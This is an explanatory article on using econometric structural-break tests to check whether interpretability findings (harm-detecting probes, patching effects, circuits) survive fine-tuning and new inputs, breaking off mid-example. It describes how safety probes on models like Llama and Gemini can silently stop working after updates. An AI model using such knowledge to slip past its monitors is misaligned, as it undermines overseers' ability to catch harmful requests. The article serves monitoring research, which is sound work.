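# Detecting when a neural network's learned mechanisms change across fine-tuning and deployment

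## Interpretability findings and the idea of a structural break

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, including which internal parts carry out a task and where in the network's computation a concept such as "harmful request" shows up. Researchers make such findings on one version of a network and one collection of inputs, but developers then go on training the network, and users send it new kinds of text. Economists have long faced a similar problem when they fit a relationship to past data and later have to decide whether it still holds. They call a change in the relationship a structural break, and they have many statistical tests for finding one. Few people have worked directly on whether those tests can also show when an interpretability finding has stopped holding.

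Suppose a company runs Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and wants to flag dangerous prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes the usual method. An engineer feeds the model a few hundred labelled prompts, some deliberately similar in wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (harmless) and "How can I kill a person?" (harmful). For each prompt, the engineer records a list of 4,096 numbers that the model computes at one of its layers. A simple classifier, called a probe, then learns a coefficient for each number and flags a prompt if the weighted sum is high enough. Probes add little computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. Google already uses them against misuse in public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026).

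The company then trains the model a little further, say to make it a better customer-service agent, and leaves the probe unchanged. The same prompt now yields a different list of numbers. The probe still returns a score for every prompt and raises no error, so someone has to check whether a high score still means "harmful request". Reusing the probe relies on what Tsatsos calls the "preserved-representation assumption", that the new model represents harmfulness similarly enough to the old one for the old classifier to keep working. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) calls this an "implicit contract". The evidence so far is mixed, with some updates doing almost no damage to probes and others a great deal.

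### What researchers look at inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 that receives inputs 3 and 1 computes 0.5 × 3 − 2 × 1 = −0.5. An activation is the vector of such results at a given layer for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

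A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training or from a released version. The open Pythia models, for instance, come with checkpoints from throughout training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. If fine-tuning moves the unit's second weight from −2 to −1.9, the same inputs give −0.4 instead of −0.5. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so the model needs fewer resources to run, also shifts the results slightly. An update is any such step from one set of weights to the next.

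Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore usually look beyond single units for features, which are directions in the space of activations that represent a recognisable property of the input. A well-known example is the refusal direction, which researchers compute by averaging the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average over similar prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should correlate well with its property, and that pushing the activation along the direction should also change what the model does, in this case how readily it refuses.

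A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that finds many features at once by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The activation for a line of algebra homework might become a large amount of "mathematical notation" plus a little "school", with thousands of other entries at zero.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The standard example involves induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, induction heads raise the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

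Researchers use patching to test whether a component matters. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save one component's activation. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replace that component's activation with the saved one. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 1% to 31%, the component's patching effect is 30 percentage points, which is evidence that it carries information about the landmark's location.

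### Structural breaks in economics

Suppose an economist has forty years of data on household income and spending and fits a straight line to them:

spending = α + β × income + error

The estimated slope β is 0.8, so each extra pound of income goes with 80 pence of extra spending. But suppose the true slope was 0.9 for the first twenty years and 0.7 for the last twenty, with incomes covering much the same range in both halves. Then 0.8 is an average of the two slopes and is wrong for both periods. A forecaster who uses it next year will overstate the spending from an extra £100 of income by £10. The change in the slope is a structural break, and the year it happened is the break date. Davidson's encyclopedia entry *Chow Test* gives the Great Depression and the arrival of the euro as events large enough to change the parameters of economic models.

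Gregory Chow developed the classic test for a structural break after building a model of American demand for cars on data from 1921 to 1953. By the end of the 1950s, Chow also had figures for 1954 to 1957 and wanted to see whether the old model could explain them. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, generalized the question to whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. Davidson notes that the old model was still good for cars. An engineer deciding whether an old probe still works on a new model faces nearly the same question.

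Robert Lucas gave economists a reason to expect structural breaks when policy changes. He argued in 1976 that the coefficients in the large forecasting models of the day summarized how people had behaved under past policies. People adjust when policy changes, so the coefficients change too, and a government cannot use them to predict what a new policy would do. The best-known relationship to fail in this way was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which policymakers had treated as stable. A probe's coefficients also summarize a network under one training regime, so a deliberate intervention such as fine-tuning is a natural place to look for a break. The parallel is limited, because Lucas's argument depends on people anticipating a policy and responding to it, whereas fine-tuning alters the weights directly.

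David Hendry studied why economic forecasts go badly wrong. He and several co-authors argued that the usual cause is an unexpected shift in the average level of a variable, and that a somewhat wrong model rarely causes such failures by itself. He therefore pressed economists to test routinely for stability. He also held that a model can forecast badly after such a shift and still be useful for analysing policy. Similarly, if an update adds a constant to every score a probe gives, its alarm may go off far too often or hardly ever, even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

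### Three ways a finding can lapse

The weights may drift while the model is still in training. Barez and colleagues report that a feature's direction keeps moving for a while after its meaning has settled. Some abilities even disappear. In small models trained on artificial data, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt emerged and then faded while the overall training error was still falling. This kind of drift has no obvious date, so a researcher who studied one checkpoint has to ask whether the finding still holds and, if not, when it stopped holding.

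A finding can also stop holding after a single update. The company in the opening case knows what day it fine-tuned its model, so it knows when to look for a change. Updates differ greatly in size. Quantization changes every weight by only a small rounding error. Tsatsos studied much larger changes, including DeepSeek's fine-tuning of existing models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

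In the remaining case the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. For a probe that averages its score over all the words, one reason is that the extra words lower the average. If twenty words of an attack score 5 each and everything else scores 0, the average is 2.5 in a prompt of forty words and 0.01 in a prompt of ten thousand, even though the probe is the same.

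Hendry and Grayham Mizon distinguished a structural break, a change in the parameters of the system under study, from a regime shift, a change in the behaviour of variables that the model takes from outside. By that definition, the longer prompts in the last case are a regime shift. But Hendry and Michael Clements also argued that whether a break appears depends on the fitted model as well as on the world. The results on long prompts support this view, since a probe that Kramár and colleagues built to use the highest-scoring word instead of the average performed better on the same prompts.

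### Matching the terms

Four terms from econometrics need a counterpart in the network.

| Term | Household spending | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The slope of spending on income | The number that states the finding, such as a probe's coefficient or a component's patching effect |
| Observation | One year's income and spending | One prompt, one checkpoint or one training run |
| Time | Calendar years | Training steps, a series of updates, or days in deployment |
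| Break date | The year the slope changed | The step, update or day at which the number changed |

The parameter that matters here is the one in the finding, not the network's weights, which machine-learning researchers also call parameters. Nearly every weight changes a little in ordinary training, so a test on the weights would detect a change almost every time, and the engineer would learn nothing about the probe.

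The analogy with structural breaks is weakest in what counts as an observation and what counts as time. An economist with annual data gets one observation a year and cannot make more, while an interpretability researcher can run ten thousand prompts overnight. But those prompts all test a single set of weights, and many may be near-copies of one another. Tsatsos's 450 training prompts fall into eight groups that share the same alarming words. Results from repeated splits of those groups overlap so much that Tsatsos warns that the reported margins of error are too narrow.

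The right unit also depends on the claim. Prompts can be the unit for a claim about one released model, but for a claim about what a training method produces, each training run counts as one observation, however many prompts the researcher uses. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers often make this choice without noticing. For example, a researcher who averages over runs with different random starting points is treating the differences between those runs as noise.

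The analogy is looser still for time. Years are evenly spaced, but a thousand training steps can change a network a great deal early on and very little near the end. Released models can also branch. Each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months, an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model, and neither came after the other in any sense that matters to a test. But network researchers have a large advantage over economists, who cannot observe the households of 1930 in the economy of 1950. Anyone with both checkpoints can run the same prompts through each and compare the results pair by pair.

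### The argument against trusting a single checkpoint

Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analysis examines one model, often at one checkpoint, which leaves unknown whether the circuit exists earlier in training or in a related model. In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues conclude that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model. They give two reasons. Two checkpoints can represent the same information along different directions, so a feature in one does not necessarily have a counterpart in the other. A different set of components can also take over a task without any loss of performance.

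*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, a February 2026 position paper by Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, goes further, arguing that an explanation of the new model alone cannot show whether what it describes is new. They set up a sequence of models M₀, M₁, … M_T, in which an intervention turns each model into the next, and measure some behaviour B at every stage. A behavioural shift occurs when B changes by more than a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, a medical chatbot tells users with urgent symptoms to call for help 85% of the time, then 90% after fine-tuning, then 20% after a change of prompt. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the final step counts as a shift. Standard methods for detecting change points could, they say, find such steps automatically. However, their sequence mixes two of the cases above, because a new prompt changes only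 the input, not the weights.

They also fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and tested it on 93 prompts that described emergencies. The original model had recommended urgent care for 29% of the prompts. The fine-tuned model did so less often, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of roughly 9 to 29 percentage points. A placebo model fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice showed no significant change. They then used an SAE to compare the original model with the one trained on bad advice. Of the 20 features that had changed most, eight had become weaker. None of these was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so an analyst with only that model would have had little chance of noticing what training had suppressed.

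This is good evidence that the older checkpoint is needed to see what changed, but much weaker evidence that findings often stop holding, because the researchers designed the fine-tuning to do harm and knew in advance there was a change to find. In earlier studies that Tsatsos cites, however, fine-tuning mostly kept a model's existing computations and added to them.

Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that testing behaviour after every update is enough. They reply that tests can detect a shift but cannot explain it, and so are little help in predicting the next one or repairing the damage. Behavioural tests have another limitation that Ciaperoni and colleagues do not raise, and it also affects their own scheme. A fine-tuned model may refuse exactly the same requests as before but encode harmfulness along a different direction. Behavioural tests would then find no change, no shift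 would cross the tolerance, and the company's old probe could be misreading every prompt. Detecting this requires tracking the interpretability finding itself.

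## Stating a finding as a quantity that can be estimated

Suppose a component's patching effect averages 30 percentage points on one checkpoint and 24 on the next. Whether this drop is a structural break depends on how much the average would vary between sets of prompts even if the model had not changed. If each average comes from a separate set of prompts and has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 1 point, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 6-point drop is more than four times that. If each average has a standard error of 5 points, the difference has a standard error of about 7, so a 6-point drop could easily be due to the choice of prompts. A break test therefore needs a number with a sampling distribution, which is the spread of values the number would take over repeated samples.

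*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) argues that searching for a circuit is a form of statistical estimation, yet researchers seldom report uncertainty about the circuits they find. They usually publish one list of components and a score for how well the list works.

### Three findings as formulas

An estimand is the true quantity that a researcher is trying to estimate. For a patching effect, let Y be the output of interest. In the earlier example, Y was the probability of "Paris", x the prompt about the Colosseum and x′ the one about the Eiffel Tower. The effect of component e on such a pair is

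S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e's activation taken from x′) − Y(x)

There it came to 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. The estimand is the mean over all the pairs of prompts in some stated population:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

The researcher estimates it by averaging over n sampled pairs, and the standard error is the standard deviation of S divided by √n. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, which they take as a sign of deep instability. That spread is manageable for a single connection chosen in advance, because 100 independent prompts reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean. But if a researcher uses noisy averages to pick a few dozen connections out of roughly 30,000, some will be picked partly by luck and will look weaker on the next checkpoint even if nothing has changed. The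 researcher should therefore measure the chosen connections again on fresh prompts before testing for a break.

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of a behaviour that the circuit preserves when the researcher ablates, or switches off, the rest of the network. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) define the behaviour Q as the change in an output measure M when the input changes from x₀ to x₁. For example, x₀ could be "The books on the table", x₁ could be "The book on the table", and M could be the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural one.

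Q = M(x₁) − M(x₀)

faithfulness = Q(circuit) / Q(full model)

Q(circuit) is computed by holding every connection outside the circuit at its value under x₀. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's whole response.

This formula covers one pair of prompts. A researcher can extend it to a population by averaging the ratios from each pair, or by adding up the responses before dividing. Suppose the full model responds by 0.80 on one pair and 0.01 on another, while the circuit responds by 0.72 and 0.05. The two ratios are 0.9 and 5, which average 2.95, but adding first gives 0.77 / 0.81, or 0.95. Wu and colleagues recommend adding first, because otherwise a few prompts with tiny denominators dominate the result. On one of their prompts, faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and by about 80 for a larger circuit. Extreme values clustered on prompts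 where the full model hardly responded, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. An update that weakened the model's response on a few prompts could therefore greatly increase an average of ratios, even if the gap between circuit and model stayed the same.

For a probe, a common estimand is the AUC:

AUC = P(score of a random harmful prompt > score of a random harmless prompt)

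The estimate is the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe puts in the right order. If three harmful prompts score 4, 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. The six pairs come from only five prompts, so they are not independent. Researchers commonly estimate the standard error with the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and recalculating the AUC. When prompts come in groups of near-copies, as Tsatsos's do, researchers should resample whole groups.

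The choice of estimand also determines which breaks a test can find. Adding a constant to every score can change the false-positive rate but not the AUC, so an engineer worried about false alarms should estimate the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

### Where the noise comes from

The choice of prompts is the most obvious source of variation. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three standard tasks and extracted a circuit with each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72, even though the model has not changed. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average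 exceeds 0.8, or about 89 shared connections.

Some of this noise comes from approximation. Patching every connection separately is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in an activation. With the simplest approximation, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation across prompts often exceeded the mean. A popular refinement, EAP-IG, moves the input from x₀ to x₁ in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the activation's total movement. This overestimates the effect of an activation that moves mostly at steps where the output doesn't respond to it. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, corrects this by multiplying gradient and movement at each step and then summing the products. They tested it on four models and three tasks, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool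 of about 10,000 each time. Circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG and were about as faithful, so better estimation can remove some of the noise.

Circuits also vary with the wording of the prompts. In tests by Méloux and colleagues, circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.799, higher than for resampled prompts, but the paraphrasing tests left out one of the three tasks. Wu and colleagues found far larger differences when they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from different templates, or sentence patterns. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, the researchers applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent".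 On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12, but the circuit favoured the wrong one by 0.22. Models trained with most of their weights at zero, which other researchers had hoped would have simpler circuits, still used different circuits for different templates.

The two sets of results are compatible. Méloux and colleagues extracted each circuit from an average over a whole dataset, which can combine the circuits for several templates into one that depends on the proportions of the templates. If a component's patching effect is 0.5 on one template and 0.1 on another, an even mix gives 0.30, and a one-to-four mix gives 0.18. A researcher who used the even mix before an update and the other mix after it would find a large break in a model that had not changed.

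Extraction settings are a third source. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year than the one in the prompt. For this task, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10, and they shared only three connections. The two circuits worked about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of the prompts. The set of important components also changed with the strength of the random noise used to corrupt the input.

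A single checkpoint is enough to measure all of this, because its owner can redraw the prompts, reword them and change the settings. Measuring the effect of the training seed takes several training runs. The seed is the random number that determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained three models from different seeds at each of five levels of sparsity, meaning the share of weights held at zero. They sorted each circuit's connections into groups and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. Between models that differed only in their seed, the average Jaccard index ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. An engineer comparing a released model with its own fine-tuned version can ignore the original seed, since both checkpoints come from the same run, but a general claim about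 a type of fine-tuning still needs several runs.

### When two checkpoints appear to share a circuit

Sheng and Fu were mainly concerned with how researchers compare circuits. They trained their models on short proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Given some hypotheses and a goal, the model has to produce the next command. For example, the goal might be to prove "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. Four tasks used a single rule and five combined several. Sheng and Fu randomized the names and added irrelevant hypotheses but never changed the rules, so that they knew the exact structure of every task.

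Sheng and Fu then compared an ordinary (dense) model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. Each had 1,024 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. For each model, they picked the ten heads through which the most circuit connections passed. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten, but this was weak evidence of a common circuit because most of the overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had exactly the same score, and the software took whichever came first in its list. The list had the same order for both models, so the software tended to pick the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the models, circuits and scores unchanged, the index fell to about 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

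Comparing groups of connections gave yet another answer, a Jaccard index of 0.163. Whether this small overlap is statistically significant depends on how the random groups used for comparison are drawn. When the researchers drew groups with equal probability, the index averaged 0.126, and only 4% of draws reached 0.163. When they made high-scoring groups more likely to be drawn, the index averaged 0.155, and 32% of draws reached 0.163.

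More direct evidence suggests that dense and sparse models rely on different heads. Using a pair with a different training seed, Sheng and Fu disabled each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much performance fell. The top tens had a Jaccard index of about 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected from random selection. This is not very surprising, because the dense and sparse models were trained separately, and heads within a layer can swap roles between training runs. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's heads, so comparing individual heads makes more sense there, although the problem with ties would remain.

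A high overlap can be just as misleading when random selection would give nearly the same value. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same checkpoint and got an overlap index of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random selection gave 0.75 to 0.77 because there were few groups to choose from.

Some other quantities were more stable. The researchers started reinforcement learning from three kinds of earlier checkpoint and measured the size of the resulting circuits as a share of all available components. Repeating the extraction or representing the heads differently changed the size by at most 0.024 on average and did not change the ranking of the three conditions. But the ranking did change with the pruning threshold. The models with the largest circuits under the strictest limit on lost performance ranked second under looser limits.

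Sheng and Fu also looked at "bridge" components, which belong to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. These made up 34% and 16% of the circuit in the two groups of models that had gained most on the combined tasks, and no more than about 5% in the rest. In one sparse model, disabling them cut accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. Disabling equal numbers of similar non-bridge components usually ruined performance on both kinds of task. The bridge components therefore seem specific to combining rules, but they are far from the most important parts of the model. Others could test this finding on a later checkpoint because it includes a set of components, a set of tasks and the size of an effect.

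### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two extractions can also disagree because more than one answer is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three units each, it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of data can determine a single value for it. Here, more prompts would not narrow down the choice of circuit, because all 85 already give the right answer.

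An extraction method returns only one of these circuits, and which one may depend on a random seed, the order of a list or a trivial change in the weights. A researcher who extracts a circuit before and after an update can therefore get two different circuits even when the update has effectively left the model unchanged.

Economists have the same problem when two variables always move together. If every household's wealth is exactly five times its income, then

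spending = 0.8 × income

and

spending = 0.3 × income + 0.1 × wealth

fit the data equally well. It makes no sense to test for a break in the coefficient on income alone, because the data never determined it. But both equations say that spending rises by 80 pence when income rises by a pound and wealth by five, and an economist can test whether that has changed. An interpretability researcher can do something similar by keeping the original circuit and measuring its faithfulness on the new checkpoint, without extracting another one. That number has a definite value however many other circuits would have worked. If it falls, the old circuit no longer accounts for the behaviour, although the researcher still has to find out what does.

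It is unclear how serious non-identifiability is in large models. In the toy networks, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size but shrank when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once. The two Llama circuits that shared three connections and worked equally well look like another case of non-identifiability. But in their later paper, Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable results do not prove non-identifiability, since sampling noise and crude approximations can also cause them.

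### Certified and causal claims

One response is to report only the parts of a circuit that are provably stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random selection of the examples, extract a circuit from the rest, and do this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if they can be confident that it would appear in more than a share τ of such runs. If p is the probability of deleting each example, the components that pass are guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay in the circuit after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

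r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The resulting circuits are smaller and often perform better. On the standard ImageNet image recognition dataset, they reached 95% accuracy using 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% using 70%. In GPT-2 small, they did three language tasks perfectly with 38% to 75% fewer connections. When the researchers extracted circuits again from unusual or altered images, the certified circuits generally changed less than the ordinary ones.

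The guarantee is narrow. With the default settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues report is 59, which requires deleting about 99% of the examples in every run and is feasible only with a large set. A fresh sample of prompts would usually differ by far more than 59 examples. The guarantee also applies to one fixed model, so it does not rule out a different circuit after fine-tuning. A paired comparison uses the same examples on both checkpoints, so a change of examples is not the main concern there. A stable answer can also be meaningless, as with the heads that Sheng and Fu's software picked by list order.

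Another response is to define claims causally, by what happens when a researcher intervenes on the network. This does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for the toy network's task and searched for parts of the network that might implement them. They required that changing a step of the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Causal definitions work better for narrower claims. The effect of patching one named component on one pair of prompts has a single correct value, which anyone with the weights can compute. Researchers can then apply a break test to the mean effect over a population of prompts.

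### What a finding has to specify

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which kind of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule and threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, the random baseline, how they represented attention heads, the level at which they compared circuits, and any control tests. For a break test, the population of inputs has to be on the list too. Take the claim "this head carries a landmark's location". A version that someone could test on a later checkpoint might look like this:

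| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Mean change in the probability of the second landmark's city when the researcher patches in the head's activation from the prompt about that landmark |
| Population of inputs | Pairs of prompts about landmarks in different cities, drawn from a published list, with equal numbers from each of six templates |
| Extraction rule | The head with the largest exact patching effect on 200 pairs, with ties broken at random; effect then measured on 500 new pairs |
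| Level of comparison | The same head, by layer and position, on both checkpoints |

The researcher has to keep all four the same before and after the update. If the mix of templates changes, or a new version of the software breaks ties differently, the test may detect that change and the researcher may wrongly attribute it to the model.

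## Testing for a change at a known update

An engineer who knows when an update happened can measure the same quantity on the checkpoints before and after it and test whether the two measurements differ, without searching for a break date. Chow's test is a test of this kind for regression models.

### The Chow test

Suppose an analyst has n₁ observations from before a suspected break and n₂ from after it, n in total. The analyst fits a regression with p coefficients, including the intercept, three times: once to the earlier observations, once to the later ones, and once to all n. Each fit leaves residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values. The sum of their squares is the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is smaller when the fit is closer.

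Two separate fits always match the data at least as closely as one pooled fit, even if nothing has changed, because their p extra coefficients can follow some of the noise. On average, each extra coefficient lowers the RSS by σ², the variance of the errors. Without a break, the gap between the pooled RSS and the two separate ones therefore averages pσ², and dividing it by p gives an estimate of σ². The separate fits provide another estimate, which stays valid if there is a break: their combined RSS divided by n − 2p. The Chow statistic is the ratio of the two estimates:

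F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / p] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2p)]

Without a break, F should be close to 1. A break increases the numerator but not the denominator. If there is no break and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, F follows a known distribution, so the analyst can look up how often chance alone would produce a value at least as large.

*Chow tests*, a help page by Gould for the statistics package Stata, uses data on 74 cars. The regression predicts a car's price from its fuel economy and weight, so p is 3. The groups are 30 cars with a repair rating of 3 and the 44 others, but the arithmetic is the same for two periods. The separate fits have RSS values of 163.8 million and 216.6 million, which total 380.4 million, and the pooled fit has an RSS of about 448.7 million. The numerator is therefore 68.3 / 3 = 22.8 million and the denominator is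 380.4 / 68 = 5.6 million, so F is 4.07. If the coefficients were the same in both groups, an F that large would occur only about 1% of the time. Most of the difference comes from weight. Each extra pound is associated with a price $3.52 higher in the first group and 5 cents higher in the second, while the coefficients on fuel economy do not differ significantly.

### When the assumptions fail

The F distribution applies only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data, which a known update makes possible. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the largest F will find breaks far too often, a problem discussed in the next section.

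The standard test also needs at least as many observations in each group as the regression has coefficients, according to the SAS manual page *Chow Tests*. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has more than 4,000 coefficients, so a few hundred labelled prompts are far too few. Chow also covered second periods too short for the standard test. With a single new observation, the test amounts to checking whether the new value falls inside the old model's prediction interval.

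The assumption of equal variance is also doubtful after an update, since fine-tuning could make a component's patching effect more erratic without changing its average. A Wald test can allow for this. It compares the two sets of estimated coefficients, b₁ and b₂, using a separate estimate of their sampling variances and covariances, V₁ and V₂, for each period:

W = (b₁ − b₂)′ (V₁ + V₂)⁻¹ (b₁ − b₂)

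For one coefficient, W is the squared difference divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. Gould's *Chow and Wald tests* explains that a Wald test with the conventional variance formula is the Chow test, but the analyst can use other formulas. The choice makes little difference in the car data, where the two coefficients on weight are 2.71 standard errors apart if the groups share one error variance and 2.67 if each has its own.

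In small samples, however, the Wald test's false alarm rate can be far from the intended 5% when the variances differ. Namba found in simulations that bootstrapping the test brought this rate substantially closer to 5% (*Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity*). For errors that are also correlated over time, Sun and Wang (2022) developed a robust version of the Chow test that still uses the F distribution (*An asymptotically F-distributed Chow test in the presence of heteroscedasticity and autocorrelation*).

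Even a correct rejection does not show that a mechanism has changed. Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*, give an example in which a one-unit increase in X always raises Y by one unit, and a hidden variable H affects both. When H stops affecting X, the slope in a regression of Y on X falls from 1.67 to 1, although X has the same effect on Y as before. Probe coefficients can have the same problem. If an update changes how strongly the activations reflect a prompt's topic, and topic is correlated with harmfulness, a newly fitted probe may have different coefficients even if the model represents harmfulness as it did before. Patching effects are less prone to this problem because the researcher sets the activation directly.

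### Running the same prompts through both checkpoints

Chow's test assumes that the observations before and after the break are separate. An interpretability researcher can do better by running every prompt through both checkpoints and testing the differences. If S_old and S_new are a component's patching effects on prompt i, then

Dᵢ = S_new,i − S_old,i

t = mean(D) / (s_D / √n)

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences. Some prompts produce large effects on both checkpoints and others produce small ones, and this shared variation cancels in the subtraction.

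For example, suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 0.30 on each checkpoint and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.30, so 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.30 / 20 = 0.015. With separate sets of prompts for the two checkpoints, the researcher would need 800 in each set to get the same standard error.

Pairing also works for regressions on properties of the prompts, such as their length or topic. These properties are the same on both checkpoints, so subtracting the old regression from the new one leaves

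Dᵢ = xᵢ′(β_new − β_old) + error

where xᵢ lists the properties of prompt i. The researcher regresses the differences on the properties and tests whether all the coefficients are zero. If only the coefficient on length differs from zero, the update has changed how the effect depends on length and nothing else in the regression.

### Exact nulls and relevant changes

All these methods test the exact null hypothesis, that the quantity has not changed at all. After an update, this is almost certainly false. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that even quantization alters every logit, the raw score a model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Changing only the hardware can also alter the output. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on two machines, always choosing the highest-scoring token,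 the texts diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order.

Whether a test rejects the exact null then depends largely on the number of prompts. Suppose an update changes a mean patching effect by 0.001, which is too small to matter, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 400 prompts, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject barely more than 5% of the time. With about 700,000 prompts, it would reject 80% of the time.

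Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, trace this problem back to the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1938. They propose testing for a change larger than a tolerance Δ, which the analyst fixes in advance:

H₀: |θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ Δ  against  H₁: |θ₁ − θ₂| > Δ

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameter's values before and after the break. One motivating case is financial risk management, where refitting a model after a tiny change might improve forecasts slightly but add transaction costs that exceed the gain. The method also estimates the break date. When the parameter is a single number and the date is known, a simple version of the test rejects H₀ if the estimated change exceeds Δ by more than 1.645 standard errors, provided that Δ is itself several standard errors.

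Failing to find a relevant change is still not evidence of stability, since the test may have had too few prompts. Dette and Wied note that an analyst who wants to certify stability can swap the hypotheses, making a change of Δ or more the null. The usual procedure for a known date is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of at least Δ and one to rule out a rise of at least Δ. If each has a 5% error rate, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

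The tolerance should depend on what people use the finding for, and it needs a fixed reference point. Five updates could each lower a patching effect by 0.07 and pass a test with a tolerance of 0.10, even though the total fall would be 0.35. The engineer should therefore compare each new checkpoint with both the previous one and the one on which the researcher made the finding. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) uses a similar reference point for gradual change, comparing later values with the average over an initial period.

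### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures a component's patching effect on 400 prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The mean effect falls from 0.62 to 0.55, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The researcher had set a tolerance of 0.10 before running the prompts.

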